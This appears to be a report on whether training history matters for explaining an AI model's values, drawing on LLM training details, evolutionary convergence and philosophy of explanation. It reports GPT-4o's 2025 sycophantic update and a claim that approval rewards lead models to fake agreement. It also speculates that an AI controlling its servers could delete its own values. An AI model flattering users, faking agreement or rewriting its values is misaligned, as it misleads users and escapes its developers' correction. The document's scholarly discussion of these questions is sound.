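# Do convergent outcomes make training history irrelevant to explaining an AI model's values?

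## What is to be explained, and what counts as training history

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer starts them at random values, and an automatic procedure adjusts them over weeks of training. People who use or audit these models often want to know why a finished model favours one kind of answer over another, and how far back in its training they must look to find out.

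Suppose a developer trains two models on the same objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. The two runs differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. When a user shows them a weak business plan, both finished models tend to point out the weakness rather than praise the plan, and they do the same across hundreds of similar tests. A tempting explanation for why they prefer honesty to flattery is that the objective rewarded honesty, and that the details of either run can be ignored because two separate runs ended in the same place.

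### From random weights to a finished model

Most developers publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data and intermediate weights for every stage of training a family of models. Training began with pretraining, which adjusts the weights slightly to make the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage of real text more probable. The version with 32 billion weights was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 100 billion that included many long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of responding to a user.

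Post-training shapes how the model replies, in three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of example replies to example prompts. The second uses pairs of replies in which one counts as better, and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the other. Olmo 3 used direct preference optimisation (DPO) for this stage. The third is reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own replies, each reply gets a score, and high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its scores are meant to capture whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written specification, and whether users like them. A preference for honesty over flattery could enter at any of these stages, but a developer can reward it most directly in reinforcement learning.

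A training run is one execution of the training process from start to finish. Its training history is everything that happened along the way, including the random seed, which is the best-known part. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the PolyPythias, a set of small models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. In these models, the seed determined both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches of text. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared runs that varied either the starting weights or the order of the data while keeping the other fixed. Data order seemed to cause slightly more variation than starting weights did, but the broad pattern of which text mattered at which point in training persisted under both changes.

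Training runs can also share a long stretch of history and then diverge. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) uses three such runs, which the Allen Institute released as versions of the second stage of its earlier OLMo 2 1B model. Their seeds are 42, 666 and 42069, and each seed puts the same 50 billion tokens in a different order. These sister runs are much more closely related than two models that began from different random weights.

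Even a fixed seed leaves room for accident, because computers round nearly every sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trace what follows for training. Graphics chips split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. One seed produces different random numbers on an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip. With ordinary software, changing the number of machines also changes the order of the data. Differences of this size need not stay small: *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that altering a single bit of the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. (Two vastly different models might still both prefer honesty. That is the whole puzzle.)

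Training history also includes the order of the stages. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers that leaned towards one demographic group or another, then checked whether the finished models leaned further than the data. After training on demonstrations, some models went through DPO and then GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning; others went through the two in reverse order. Models that finished with GRPO exaggerated the lean least, while those that finished with DPO exaggerated it strongly. Liu and colleagues conclude that order matters. It probably does, but by default they kept the data balanced until the final stage, so reversing the order also changed which method received the skewed data.

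The remaining part of training history is the developers' decisions. Ettinger and colleagues ran the second stage of their 32-billion-weight model twice, with different seeds, and merged the two results because the merged model scored better than either one alone. They tried four learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, during training on demonstrations. After the first release, they extended reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, stopping because they lacked the computing power to continue. Over those extra steps, the model's score on safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. These tests measure conduct, though not honesty, and the decision about when to stop training had a large effect on the score.

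### What "value" means here

In this report, a value is a model's stable tendency to prefer some outcomes or answers over others across many situations, as measured by its choices. Researchers measure this tendency in several ways.

One is the forced choice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described two states of the world to a model, asked which it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They put each pair in both orders, since models can favour whichever option comes first, and pooled the answers. They then looked for a set of scores that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility and a variance. Let $d$ be the average for outcome $x$ minus the average for outcome $y$, and let $s^2$ be the sum of their two variances. The model then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

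$$p = \Phi(d/s),$$

with $\Phi$ standing for the cumulative normal curve. Suppose "the user hears an unwelcome truth" scores one point above "the user hears a pleasing falsehood", and each has a variance of one half. The formula then gives $\Phi(1)$, so the model should pick the truth about 84 per cent of the time. If one set of scores fits the choices well, the preferences hang together. For the largest models in the study, the chance of a cycle (A over B, B over C, yet C over A) fell below 1 per cent.

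Surveys are the other main instrument. Liu and colleagues took opinion questions on which two groups of Americans give different majority answers, and counted how often a model's answer matched each group's majority answer. Their agreement score is the first group's share of those matches, so 0.5 means the model matched both groups equally often. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) let models answer in free text, had another model label each answer as support, neutral or oppose, and defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each label.

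Whether two models "ended up with the same values" depends on how their values are measured. Suppose two groups give opposite answers to 100 survey questions. One model sides with the first group on the first fifty questions and with the second group on the rest, and another model does the reverse. Both score 0.5 for agreement with either group, yet they disagree on every question. A milder version of this occurs in practice. The sister models studied by van der Wal and colleagues mostly reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but their agreement on individual answers settled at around 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

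Whether models have values in a richer sense is disputed. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that many people assume they do not, but argue that coherence which grows with model size is evidence that they do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and also conclude, in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, that models have values, despite finding much inconsistency. At a setting meant to keep randomness low, two leading models contradicted themselves over five repeats on more than half of the subjective questions. Those questions asked which emoji suited a tweet, which is a rather weak proxy for a value. Zhang and colleagues rely more on their findings that a model's answers vary around a stable centre and that advanced models have similar centres.

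A sceptic can accept all these numbers, because they show only which answers a model gives when asked, not whether it wants anything or would act the same way with real tools. The rest of this report doesn't depend on settling those questions, since a stable pattern of choices needs explaining either way.

### Two readings of "the objective"

"The training objective explains the values" sounds like one claim. It is at least two, because "objective" has a narrow and a broad use.

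The narrow objective is the loss or reward that training optimises, and nothing else. Bhatia and colleagues write out the usual formulas. For demonstrations, with $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ standing for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

Training lowers the loss by making the demonstrated replies more probable. The loss formula has no term for honesty or anything else about a reply's content, so the same formula can produce candour or flattery, depending on the demonstrations. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same three-billion-weight model with the same loss on two popular sets of demonstrations, then asked it about immigration. One set raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. The other raised it by only 0.01 and moved the model towards supportive answers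 instead. The narrow claim therefore fails, at least for this stage of training.

It has a better chance with reinforcement learning, where the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The reward $r$ can favour honest replies over flattering ones, so this objective has content. The claim would then be that such a reward leads to honest models regardless of the base model, prompts, architecture and seed. Experiments could refute this bold claim.

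The second term, however, penalises the model for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood when the stage began, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The reference model is a product of earlier training, so the formula itself depends on some of the training history.

A natural response is to define the objective more broadly, so that it includes the loss or reward, the data, the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that turns the loss into changes of weights) and any reference model. The claim that this broad objective explains why a model prefers honesty is very plausible, but it is much less interesting, because the objective now includes nearly everything anyone might have cited as a rival explanation. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the advice to ignore what the developers did. Choosing the data and the reward is a large part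 of what developers do, so those choices belong to both the broad objective and the training history.

Donaghy and colleagues have, in effect, built the limiting case. They fixed the order of the data, the random draws and the rounding so tightly that anyone can replay any single step of pretraining on a home computer and get exactly the same bits. If all of that counts as "the objective", then the objective completely determines the base model, including its values, but only because this definition of the objective includes the training history.

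Short of that limit, the broad claim still has a little content. It implies that if we hold the package fixed and vary the seed, the data order and the hardware, the model's values should stay the same. That could turn out to be false. But the claim covers only a few sources of chance, so it doesn't justify ignoring the rest of the training history.

### Why this rather than what?

The other source of trouble is the word "why". A request for an explanation usually means "why this *rather than* that?", even when the alternative is unstated. Philosophers call such questions contrastive. Changing the alternative can change the right answer, even though the model is the same.

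The reward used in training is a good candidate for explaining why a model is honest rather than flattering. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its account describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, but this is the right kind of explanation because it implies that the model would have behaved differently with a different balance of rewards.

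One way to explain a model's values is to explain why they differ from those of a sister run trained with the same reward. If both models prefer honesty, there is no difference in that value to explain. If they differ elsewhere, such as in their answers to one awkward question, the shared reward can't explain the difference. The explanation has to be something the runs don't share, which means the seed, the data order or the hardware.

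No formula can explain why OpenAI chose this objective rather than another. The company added the thumbs signal because it looked beneficial when tested alone. Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and began withdrawing it three days later. The question of how ChatGPT came to flatter people, and whether it might happen again, is largely about those decisions.

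In the opening case, several models have different training histories but share an objective, and they end with the same value under some stated description. The inference is that their histories are therefore irrelevant to explaining that value.

There are three views on whether convergent outcomes make training history irrelevant to explaining a model's values. The first is that they do, because the objective would have led to the same value from many starting points, and the path a particular run took is incidental. The second is that they never do, because a model's values came about through one actual chain of events, and an account that omits it has not explained that model. The third is that they do for some questions but not others, because history can be left out when certain other factors are held fixed but matters when they are not.

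## The case for explaining values by the objective alone

The view that training history is irrelevant to explaining a model's values has a good precedent in evolutionary biology. In *Equilibrium explanation*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1983) argued that scientists can sometimes explain why a system is in a certain state without knowing how it got there, by showing that it would have reached that state from almost any starting point. His best-known example is R. A. Fisher's account of why so many species have about as many males as females.

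### Fisher's argument in numbers

In a generation of 80 females and 20 males who together have 160 children, the females average 160/80 = 2 children each and the males average 160/20 = 8, because every child has one mother and one father. The parents of that generation therefore had, on average, two grandchildren through each daughter and eight through each son.

Parents differ in the mix of sons and daughters they tend to have. A couple with eight daughters and two sons can expect 8 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 32 grandchildren. A couple with five of each can expect 50, and a couple with ten sons can expect 80. If children partly inherit the tendency to have sons, that tendency spreads and males become more common. When there are 20 females and 80 males, a daughter brings eight grandchildren and a son two, so the tendency to have daughters spreads instead.

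In general, if $m$ is the share of males, a son's expected offspring divided by a daughter's is

$$\frac{1-m}{m}.$$

This equals 4 when $m$ is 0.2, 0.25 when $m$ is 0.8, and 1 only when $m$ is 0.5. Then parents gain nothing by favouring either sex. In a generation of 50 females and 50 males, each child brings 3.2 grandchildren on average, so a couple with ten children can expect 32 whatever the mix of sons and daughters.

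Hamilton (1967) notes that the result holds under polygamy. (If five males father all 160 children, the average over all twenty is still eight.) It also holds when the two sexes die at different rates, provided those rates are unrelated to the genes that affect the sex ratio. It does depend on how much effort each sex takes to raise. Carl Düsing had published a mathematical model in 1884, and Fisher, as Sober recounts in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, added the effort parents put into their young. Strictly, then, the balance is between the total effort that goes into each sex. If a son took twice as much effort to raise as a daughter, the population would settle at two daughters for every son.

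Suppose one population began with 80 per cent females because its few founders happened to carry genes for having daughters, while a neighbouring population began with 70 per cent males. After enough generations, both have even sex ratios. A biologist who learned about the founders would know more about the population, but not about why its ratio is even today, because it would have been even with other founders too. The founders' genes are conditionally irrelevant, meaning that changing them makes no difference to the outcome once Fisher's conditions hold.

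### How much of the past can go

How much history an explanation can leave out depends on the kind of equilibrium. Pendergraft, in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*, sets out Sober's distinction between global and local equilibria. A system reaches a global equilibrium from any starting point, or nearly any. It reaches a local one only from within some range, so the explanation has to include the fact that it started there. The narrower the range, the more history the explanation needs. Sober's claim that we can explain an event despite "considerable ignorance of the actual forces and initial conditions" was only about equilibria at the global end.

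Even a global equilibrium can have exceptions. In an example Pendergraft takes from Sober, a population has two traits, and selection favours whichever is rarer. The population reaches the same mixture from every starting point except the two where one trait has already died out, because selection can't bring that trait back. Pendergraft calls these two starting points absorbing states.

The reasoning carries over to training fairly easily, at least on paper. Suppose a model can answer a weak business plan with a candid reply, which has probability $p$, or a flattering one, which has probability $1-p$. The reward is 1 for candour and 0 for flattery. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each step raises the log-odds of the candid reply by an average amount proportional to

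$$p(1-p).$$

This is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so runs that start at 0.2 and 0.6 both head towards 1, and the seed affects only how fast they get there. At $p = 0$, the absorbing state, the model never gives the candid reply, so it never earns the reward for it and $p$ stays at 0.

This is the strongest form of the objective view. The starting weights correspond to the founders' genes, and the reward corresponds to Fisher's conditions. Choosing the reward changes where the process ends, while choosing the order of two batches of data might change only the route. But a real model has billions of weights that serve every prompt at once, so a step that improves one reply can make another worse. The toy case shows what would make history irrelevant, not that real training works that way.

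The strength of the claim also depends on which starting points it covers. If a reward for candour produces honest models from any seed, given one particular base model, the equilibrium is rather local. The claim that it does so from any base model is much stronger, and two runs that share a base model are no evidence for it.

### Detail that makes no difference

An obvious reply is that a fuller explanation must still be better than a shorter one, even if the shorter one is adequate. Jackson and Pettit (1992), in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, describe it as natural and pervasive to assume that, other things being equal, an explanation is better the more finely it follows the mechanism that produced the outcome. They quote the social theorist Jon Elster, for whom a more detailed explanation is "also an end in itself".

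Their counterexample is a sealed glass vessel that cracks when someone heats water in it. One molecule started the crack by striking the glass in the right place with enough force, but because the water was boiling, another would have done the same if that one had missed. Explaining the crack by the boiling water therefore includes a fact that a perfect record of that molecule would leave out, which is that the glass was going to crack anyway. On the objective view, the reward corresponds to the boiling water, and the batch of text that happened to tip a model towards candour corresponds to the molecule.

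Jackson and Pettit only partly support this case, though. They accept both coarse and fine explanations, a position they call "ecumenism", because each kind gives information that the other lacks. Their argument justifies leaving the molecule out of an explanation, but it doesn't show that a question about the molecule is a bad one.

Philosophers have a stronger argument for leaving detail out, which starts from multiple realizability, the idea that different underlying arrangements can produce the same higher-level state. Hilary Putnam's example was a rigid board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. A square peg slightly less than an inch high fits through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam thought that deducing this from the positions of all the peg's atoms would be a terrible explanation, if it explained anything at all, because the atoms could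 be arranged in countless other ways and the peg would still stick. The shapes and the rigidity explain the result. Jerry Fodor made a similar point about economics. People have paid each other in coins, shells and ledger entries, which have nothing interesting in common physically, so a law about money can't be a law about any one of them.

Robert Batterman applied the argument to physics. As a fluid approaches its critical temperature, the difference in density between its liquid and vapour shrinks to zero, roughly as the one-third power of the distance from that temperature. Chemically different fluids and certain magnets share this exponent, a pattern physicists call universality. Details that differ between these substances can't explain the exponent they share.

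If this is right, then when ten training runs with different seeds all produce a model that prefers honesty, the seed does not explain the preference, because changing the seed didn't change it.

One limit on this argument is that training history is irrelevant only within some range of variation. The atoms in Putnam's peg can be arranged in many ways without affecting the explanation, but not in a way that makes the peg soft. Similarly, training with ten different seeds can show that the choice of seed doesn't matter, perhaps only for seeds with effects close to those of the ten. It can't show whether the order of training stages or a different set of demonstrations would matter, because nobody varied those.

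Batterman's own example shows the other limit. Physicists can explain why fluids and magnets share an exponent. They use a mathematical method, the renormalisation group, to show why the microscopic differences stop mattering at larger scales. Fisher's argument gives the same kind of explanation for sex ratios. Agreement among models still needs explaining until someone shows why the differences between their histories don't affect the result. Without that, the agreement could be luck, or the result of something else that the runs share.

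Clarke argues in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail* that philosophers who praise abstraction only appear to agree, because they have four different varieties of abstractness in mind. Omitting a factor because it makes no difference is much easier to defend than omitting it because it is messy. Only the first kind of omission supports the objective view, and it requires evidence that the factor makes no difference.

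### The problem, not the lineage

Biology offers something closer to repeated training runs. Sharks and dolphins evolved their streamlined bodies separately, an example of what biologists call convergent evolution. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has made such convergence the centre of his account of life's history. Octopuses and humans both have eyes that work like cameras, with a lens that throws an image on a retina, but their last common ancestor had nothing so elaborate. Conway Morris infers that the physical problem of forming an image allows few good solutions, and that lineages under pressure to see well will tend to evolve them. On his view, the problem explains the solution and the lineage is incidental. According to *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021), he extends this claim to human-like intelligence, which he holds was not only predictable but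 probable.

Hannun expects convergence where selection is strong, because the stronger the selection for a trait in a given way of life, the less its appearance depends on starting conditions and outside disturbances. The evolutionary record is mixed, as this account would suggest. Multicellular organisms have evolved independently at least 25 times. Powered flight has evolved four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Human-like intelligence has evolved only once, and the wheel has probably evolved only once too, in the rotating tail that drives some bacteria. When a trait evolves repeatedly, that is good evidence that the problem it solves shapes the solution. A trait that evolved once could be a probable outcome or a fluke, which is why Conway Morris's claim about intelligence is much weaker than his claim about eyes.

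The four fliers also show that whether function explains a trait depends on how specifically the trait is described. Aerodynamics explains why each has wings with a broad, light surface to push against the air. But a bat's wing is skin stretched over long fingers, a bird's is made of feathers, and an insect's isn't a modified arm. Explaining the finger bones in a bat's wing requires the fact that bats descend from animals with fingers. In the same way, an objective might explain why several models prefer candid replies without explaining why each phrases bad news the way it does.

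### Applying convergence to AI

Some people who work on AI safety expect similar training processes to generally reach essentially the same solution, whatever happens early in a run. This conjecture is known as low path dependence. Fisher could derive his equilibrium from the fact that every child has one mother and one father, and a derivation of a large language model's values would need a comparably firm starting point.

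In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) bases a version of this argument on pretraining. She suggests that the most efficient way to get good at predicting text may be to build an internal model of the world, including concepts such as honesty and risk. If so, any model that trains hard enough on that objective should acquire those concepts. She relies on other people's studies of the inside of models to make this premise plausible. If the premise is true, it would explain why separate models understand honesty, which is different from preferring it. A model needs the concept of honesty to predict a swindler's dialogue just as much as to predict a saint's.

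Sekatskaya explicitly appeals to convergent evolution in her argument about morality. She proposes that social beings of any kind would probably adopt certain norms once they were intelligent enough, since following those norms is a stable way to cooperate and survive. Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group, since a social species without one is prone to extinction. Future AI agents might arrive at such norms for the same reason humans did, or keep norms inherited from earlier models, as long as they live among other agents and cooperation continues to benefit everyone.

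She offers this as a possibility for future systems and reports no experiments. She also raises the most serious difficulty, which is that a sufficiently advanced AI with control of its own servers could delete its equivalent of the moral feelings that evolution gave humans, which humans can't readily rewrite. She compares this to taking a "Psychopathy Pill", which a person who cares about babies would refuse even for a reward. She hopes that an AI that identified with its values would refuse too, but she thinks this would require developers to stop imposing values by force and to grant such systems rights. The supposed equilibrium is therefore local and depends on demanding conditions.

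The analogy has another weakness. Convergence in Conway Morris's sense requires lineages that found the same solution separately, but Sekatskaya says that models can absorb human norms from their training text. Two models that took the same norm from the same human writing inherited it rather than converging on it, just as two sister species inherit the same fins from a common ancestor.

Sekatskaya's argument, if it works, supports the claim that the path doesn't matter, but hardly the claim that the objective explains the values. If any intelligent social agent would arrive at cooperative norms, agents with quite different objectives would arrive at them too. The need to cooperate would then explain the norms, and the training objective would be as irrelevant to them as the seed. Sekatskaya also has a low opinion of the usual training objectives, arguing that rewarding a model for human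 approval encourages it to fake agreement.

### Is this still a causal explanation?

Sober presented equilibrium explanations as an alternative to causal ones. He argued that an account listing many possible routes to parity may fail to identify the cause of parity in a particular population. Many philosophers now think he drew the wrong conclusion. If they are right, a model's causal history may seem necessary to explain its values after all.

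In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Potochnik discusses two ways to explain why a cup of coffee has cooled to 70 degrees Fahrenheit. The short explanation is that the cup has been in a 70-degree office for hours. The longer one adds that eight ounces of coffee started at 170 degrees four hours ago, and calculates how fast evaporation, conduction, convection and radiation carried the heat away. Potochnik counts the short explanation as causal in a broad sense, even though it leaves out the process. She draws on James Woodward, who treats causes as things one could change in order to change the effect, and on Jaakko Kuorikoski, who applied that idea to equilibria in detail. Warming the office to 75 degrees would bring the coffee to 75, but starting with iced tea would still leave the drink at room temperature.

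So equilibrium explanations do identify causes, and Sober was probably wrong to deny it. The irrelevance claim does not depend on his denial, because it is about which causes belong in the explanation. An explanation of the drink's final temperature includes the temperature of the room but not the drink's starting temperature. Likewise, an explanation of the sex ratio includes the relative parental investment that sons and daughters require, but not the founders' genes. Even Pendergraft, who defends a causal requirement on explanation, concedes this point by giving up the principle that an explanation improves in proportion to the causal information in it.

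On the causal reading, the objective view is more demanding, and I think more interesting, than a mere preference for short explanations. Anyone who holds that the reward explains a model's honesty must predict that changing the reward would change that preference and that changing the random seed would not. Potochnik adds that a good explanation of this kind conveys the range of circumstances in which the dependence holds. "The reward explains it" is therefore incomplete until someone says for which base models, which data and how much training. She also allows that some outcomes depend so delicately on so many factors that tracing the actual process may be the only explanation available.

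Leaving a factor out of an explanation because it is irrelevant is easily confused with leaving it out to focus on something else. *Optimality Explanations* describes "censored" causal explanations, which deliberately omit some causal factors to concentrate on one part of the process. A biologist may leave out everything except natural selection to see what selection alone would do. This is sensible, but the omitted factors may still have changed the result. Similarly, a researcher who leaves the random seed out of an account of a model's values for convenience has not shown that the seed is irrelevant.

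### Staying there and getting there

A different objection, compatible with all of this, is that an equilibrium explains why a state lasts but not how a particular system reached it. According to Sober, Fisher's model entails that the sex ratio "should evolve to 1:1 and stay there" if mating is random and couples differ in their mix of sons and daughters. But a population can stay at 1:1 without having evolved to it. If settlers stocked an island last year with 50 male and 50 female goats, Fisher's argument would explain why the goats' descendants will stay near parity, but not why the original herd was even, which is that the settlers brought equal numbers.

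A model could be like the goats. Suppose pretraining on many frank book reviews gave it a preference for candid replies, and the reward for candour then maintained that preference. The reward would have produced the preference in a model that lacked it, but in this model pretraining had already done so.

Defenders of the objective view can best reply by separating two questions. One is how this model came to prefer candour, and any answer to that has to mention the book reviews. The other is why the model prefers candour to flattery, and the reward is enough to explain that, since the model would have had the preference with or without the reviews. I think this reply works, but it shows that history is irrelevant only to the second question. Its defenders have to concede that history matters to the first, which is an ordinary thing to mean by "explain this model's values".

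The objection is also stronger for AI models than for populations, because training stops. Selection on the sex ratio never does, so a population that drifts away from parity soon starts to drift back. Once a developer freezes a model's weights, the reward no longer corrects anything, and if another developer later trains the model on a different reward, the old one does not counteract the change. An equilibrium explanation can therefore account for the persistence of a model's values only while training continues. For a finished model, it depends on training having lasted long enough to reach the equilibrium. Potochnik's coffee reached room temperature because it had been standing for hours, but developers may have to stop reinforcement learning earlier than they would like, as those of Olmo 3 did. Explaining the values of a model whose training stopped early is like explaining the temperature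 of coffee after ten minutes, which requires knowing how hot it was when it was poured.

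## The case that training history always matters

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape to some early moment, erasing everything that came later and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve a second time, even in a million replays. On his account, a historical outcome is "dependent, or contingent, upon everything that came before", unlike the final temperature of a cup of coffee, which will be room temperature however hot the coffee was at the start. Explaining a historical outcome E means telling a story in which E arose because D came before it, and D because of C, B and A. If any of those stages had gone differently, E would not exist.

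Someone who thinks training history always matters would explain a model's preference for candid replies by tracing its whole training history, including the objective and everything else that happened during training. This is an actual-sequence explanation.

### Two meanings of "contingent"

Gould never defined contingency. In his thought experiment, the tape sometimes restarts from identical conditions and sometimes with a small detail changed. The philosopher John Beatty distinguished two meanings of "contingency" that match these versions in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006).

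One meaning is that nobody could have predicted the outcome from the starting point. Beatty illustrates this with a computer simulation of populations of 100 organisms without selection, in which a gene starts at the same frequency each time but drifts to different frequencies by chance. The other meaning is that the outcome depended on particular earlier events, which requires more than having a history. A marble at the bottom of a bowl has a history, but it could have rolled there from many places and its position doesn't show which one, so where it ended up doesn't depend on its history in Beatty's sense.

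The outcome of a training run can be predictable and still depend on one detail of the training. The OPEN-1B software makes pretraining exactly repeatable, so anyone who repeats a run will get the same result. But the finished model might be candid because of one batch of text in the second week. To test that, a researcher would have to change the batch and repeat the run.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

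In 1988, Richard Lenski began a small version of the experiment that Gould later wrote nobody could perform. He founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone, each in its own flask of broth with a little glucose as food. Zachary Blount, who worked on the project, describes the routine in American Scientist (2017). Every day, a researcher moves 1 per cent of each population to fresh broth, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over six or seven generations. Every 500 generations, the team freezes a sample. The bacteria survive freezing, so the team can restart a population from any sample.

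*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews the twelve populations after 65,000 generations. All of them grew faster and had larger cells than their ancestor, and most had reached very similar fitness in the broth. Many of the same genes had mutated in different populations, though rarely at the same letter of DNA. But half the populations had evolved much higher mutation rates, and populations that did equally well in the usual broth could differ considerably on other foods.

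The broth also contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, one flask turned much cloudier than the rest because its bacteria had begun to eat the citrate. No other population has evolved the ability since, according to *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025).

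This population may have gained the ability to eat citrate through a single very rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time. Or earlier mutations, useless for eating citrate by themselves, may have made the ability easier to evolve. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by restarting the population from frozen samples of different ages. If a single rare mutation were enough, old and recent samples should have been about equally likely to produce citrate eaters. In replays covering more than 40 trillion cells, the ability evolved again 17 times, always from clones of generation 20,000 or later. No citrate eaters appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones taken in the first 15,000 generations.

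Later work reconstructed much of the history. Early on, the bacteria evolved to eat glucose quickly but wastefully, leaking acetate into the broth. Some of their descendants evolved to eat the acetate, using a cycle of reactions that also processes citrate. Around generation 31,000, one of these acetate eaters duplicated a stretch of DNA, which switched on a gene for importing citrate when oxygen was present. Some other populations had evolved similar adaptations to acetate, but none had all of them. Without the last of these adaptations, importing citrate harms the cell.

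Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that the ability to eat citrate would have been slightly useful to the original ancestor as well. In the early generations, however, citrate eaters would have lost out to rivals with better mutations for using glucose. Those mutations then made the ability harmful, until later mutations made it useful again.

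The twelve populations shared an ancestor, a broth and a pressure to grow fast, which explains why all twelve grow faster than their ancestor did but not why only one eats citrate. The AI equivalent would be a dozen training runs with the same reward, one of which produced a model that refuses a kind of request the others accept.

Even here, history mattered for only part of the process. Once some cells could eat a little citrate, any mutation that improved the ability was an advantage, and Blount says the evolution of good citrate eaters was no longer contingent from then on. Other researchers have obtained citrate eaters by selecting for them intensely for a long time. Minnich and Hovde, who have long disputed the usual reading of the experiment, suggest that the single success in Lenski's flasks gives an impression of contingency. The safer conclusion is that the ability depended on earlier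 mutations under Lenski's conditions, where nothing selected for it directly until it existed.

History can matter in the evolution of *E. coli* when mutations interact, meaning that a mutation's effect on fitness depends on which mutations came before it. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that without such interactions, later mutations would not depend on earlier ones, and there would be no meaningful contingency.

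Training steps also interact. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0. Batch A moves it halfway to 1, and batch B moves it halfway to 0. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. Training on B and then A leaves it at 0 and then takes it to 0.5. If A always added 0.5 and B always subtracted 0.25, the order wouldn't matter. In real training, each adjustment depends on the weights left by the previous one, so order can matter. But not every effect of history lasts. In this example, each step halves the influence of the starting weight, so that influence soon becomes negligible.

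### When convergence fails

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species. In 35 of them, researchers ran initially identical populations side by side, as Lenski did. In 14, researchers first gave populations different histories and then put them in the same environment, which tests more directly whether selection can erase the effects of those histories.

In the first study designed to measure this, researchers took a clone from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They grew three new populations from each clone on maltose, another sugar. The clones differed greatly in their initial fitness on maltose, but after 1,000 generations the populations had largely converged. Several later studies found the same for fitness, though traces of history often remained in the genes. In other studies, convergence was incomplete. The longer populations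 had been apart, and the more their earlier environments had differed, the less likely selection was to make them converge.

Blount and colleagues find a similar pattern in nature, where close relatives evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both feed on grubs they extract from wood. A woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long, thin finger. Their methods differ because each lineage adapted the body parts it already had.

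The review explains when history matters by picturing a landscape in which height stands for fitness. Selection tends to move a population uphill. Given time, populations will reach a single peak from anywhere, but if there are several peaks, the starting point and the order of mutations help determine which one a population climbs. Blount and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation risks being circular, because most of what biologists know about these landscapes comes from the same experiments it is meant to explain.

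Examples of convergence also can't show how common it is. Sabre teeth have evolved at least five times, but nobody knows how many other lineages faced the same conditions without evolving them. Blount and colleagues conclude that Gould's belief in pervasive contingency "remains debatable". Outcomes often repeat in the laboratory, at least when the populations are similar and the outcome is described broadly. That is evidence against the claim that history always makes a difference, but there are still plenty of cases in which it does.

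### Early circuits and final goals

The historical view fits the conjecture in AI safety that path dependence is high, the opposite of the low path dependence conjecture. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of the training process and its dynamics. They describe the two extremes in terms of circuits, parts of a network that work together on some task.

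| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | End differently, depending on which circuits formed early | End much alike |
| A test halfway through training | Says a lot about the finished model | Can miss drastic late changes |
| Early circuits | Survive to the end | Often give way to new ones |
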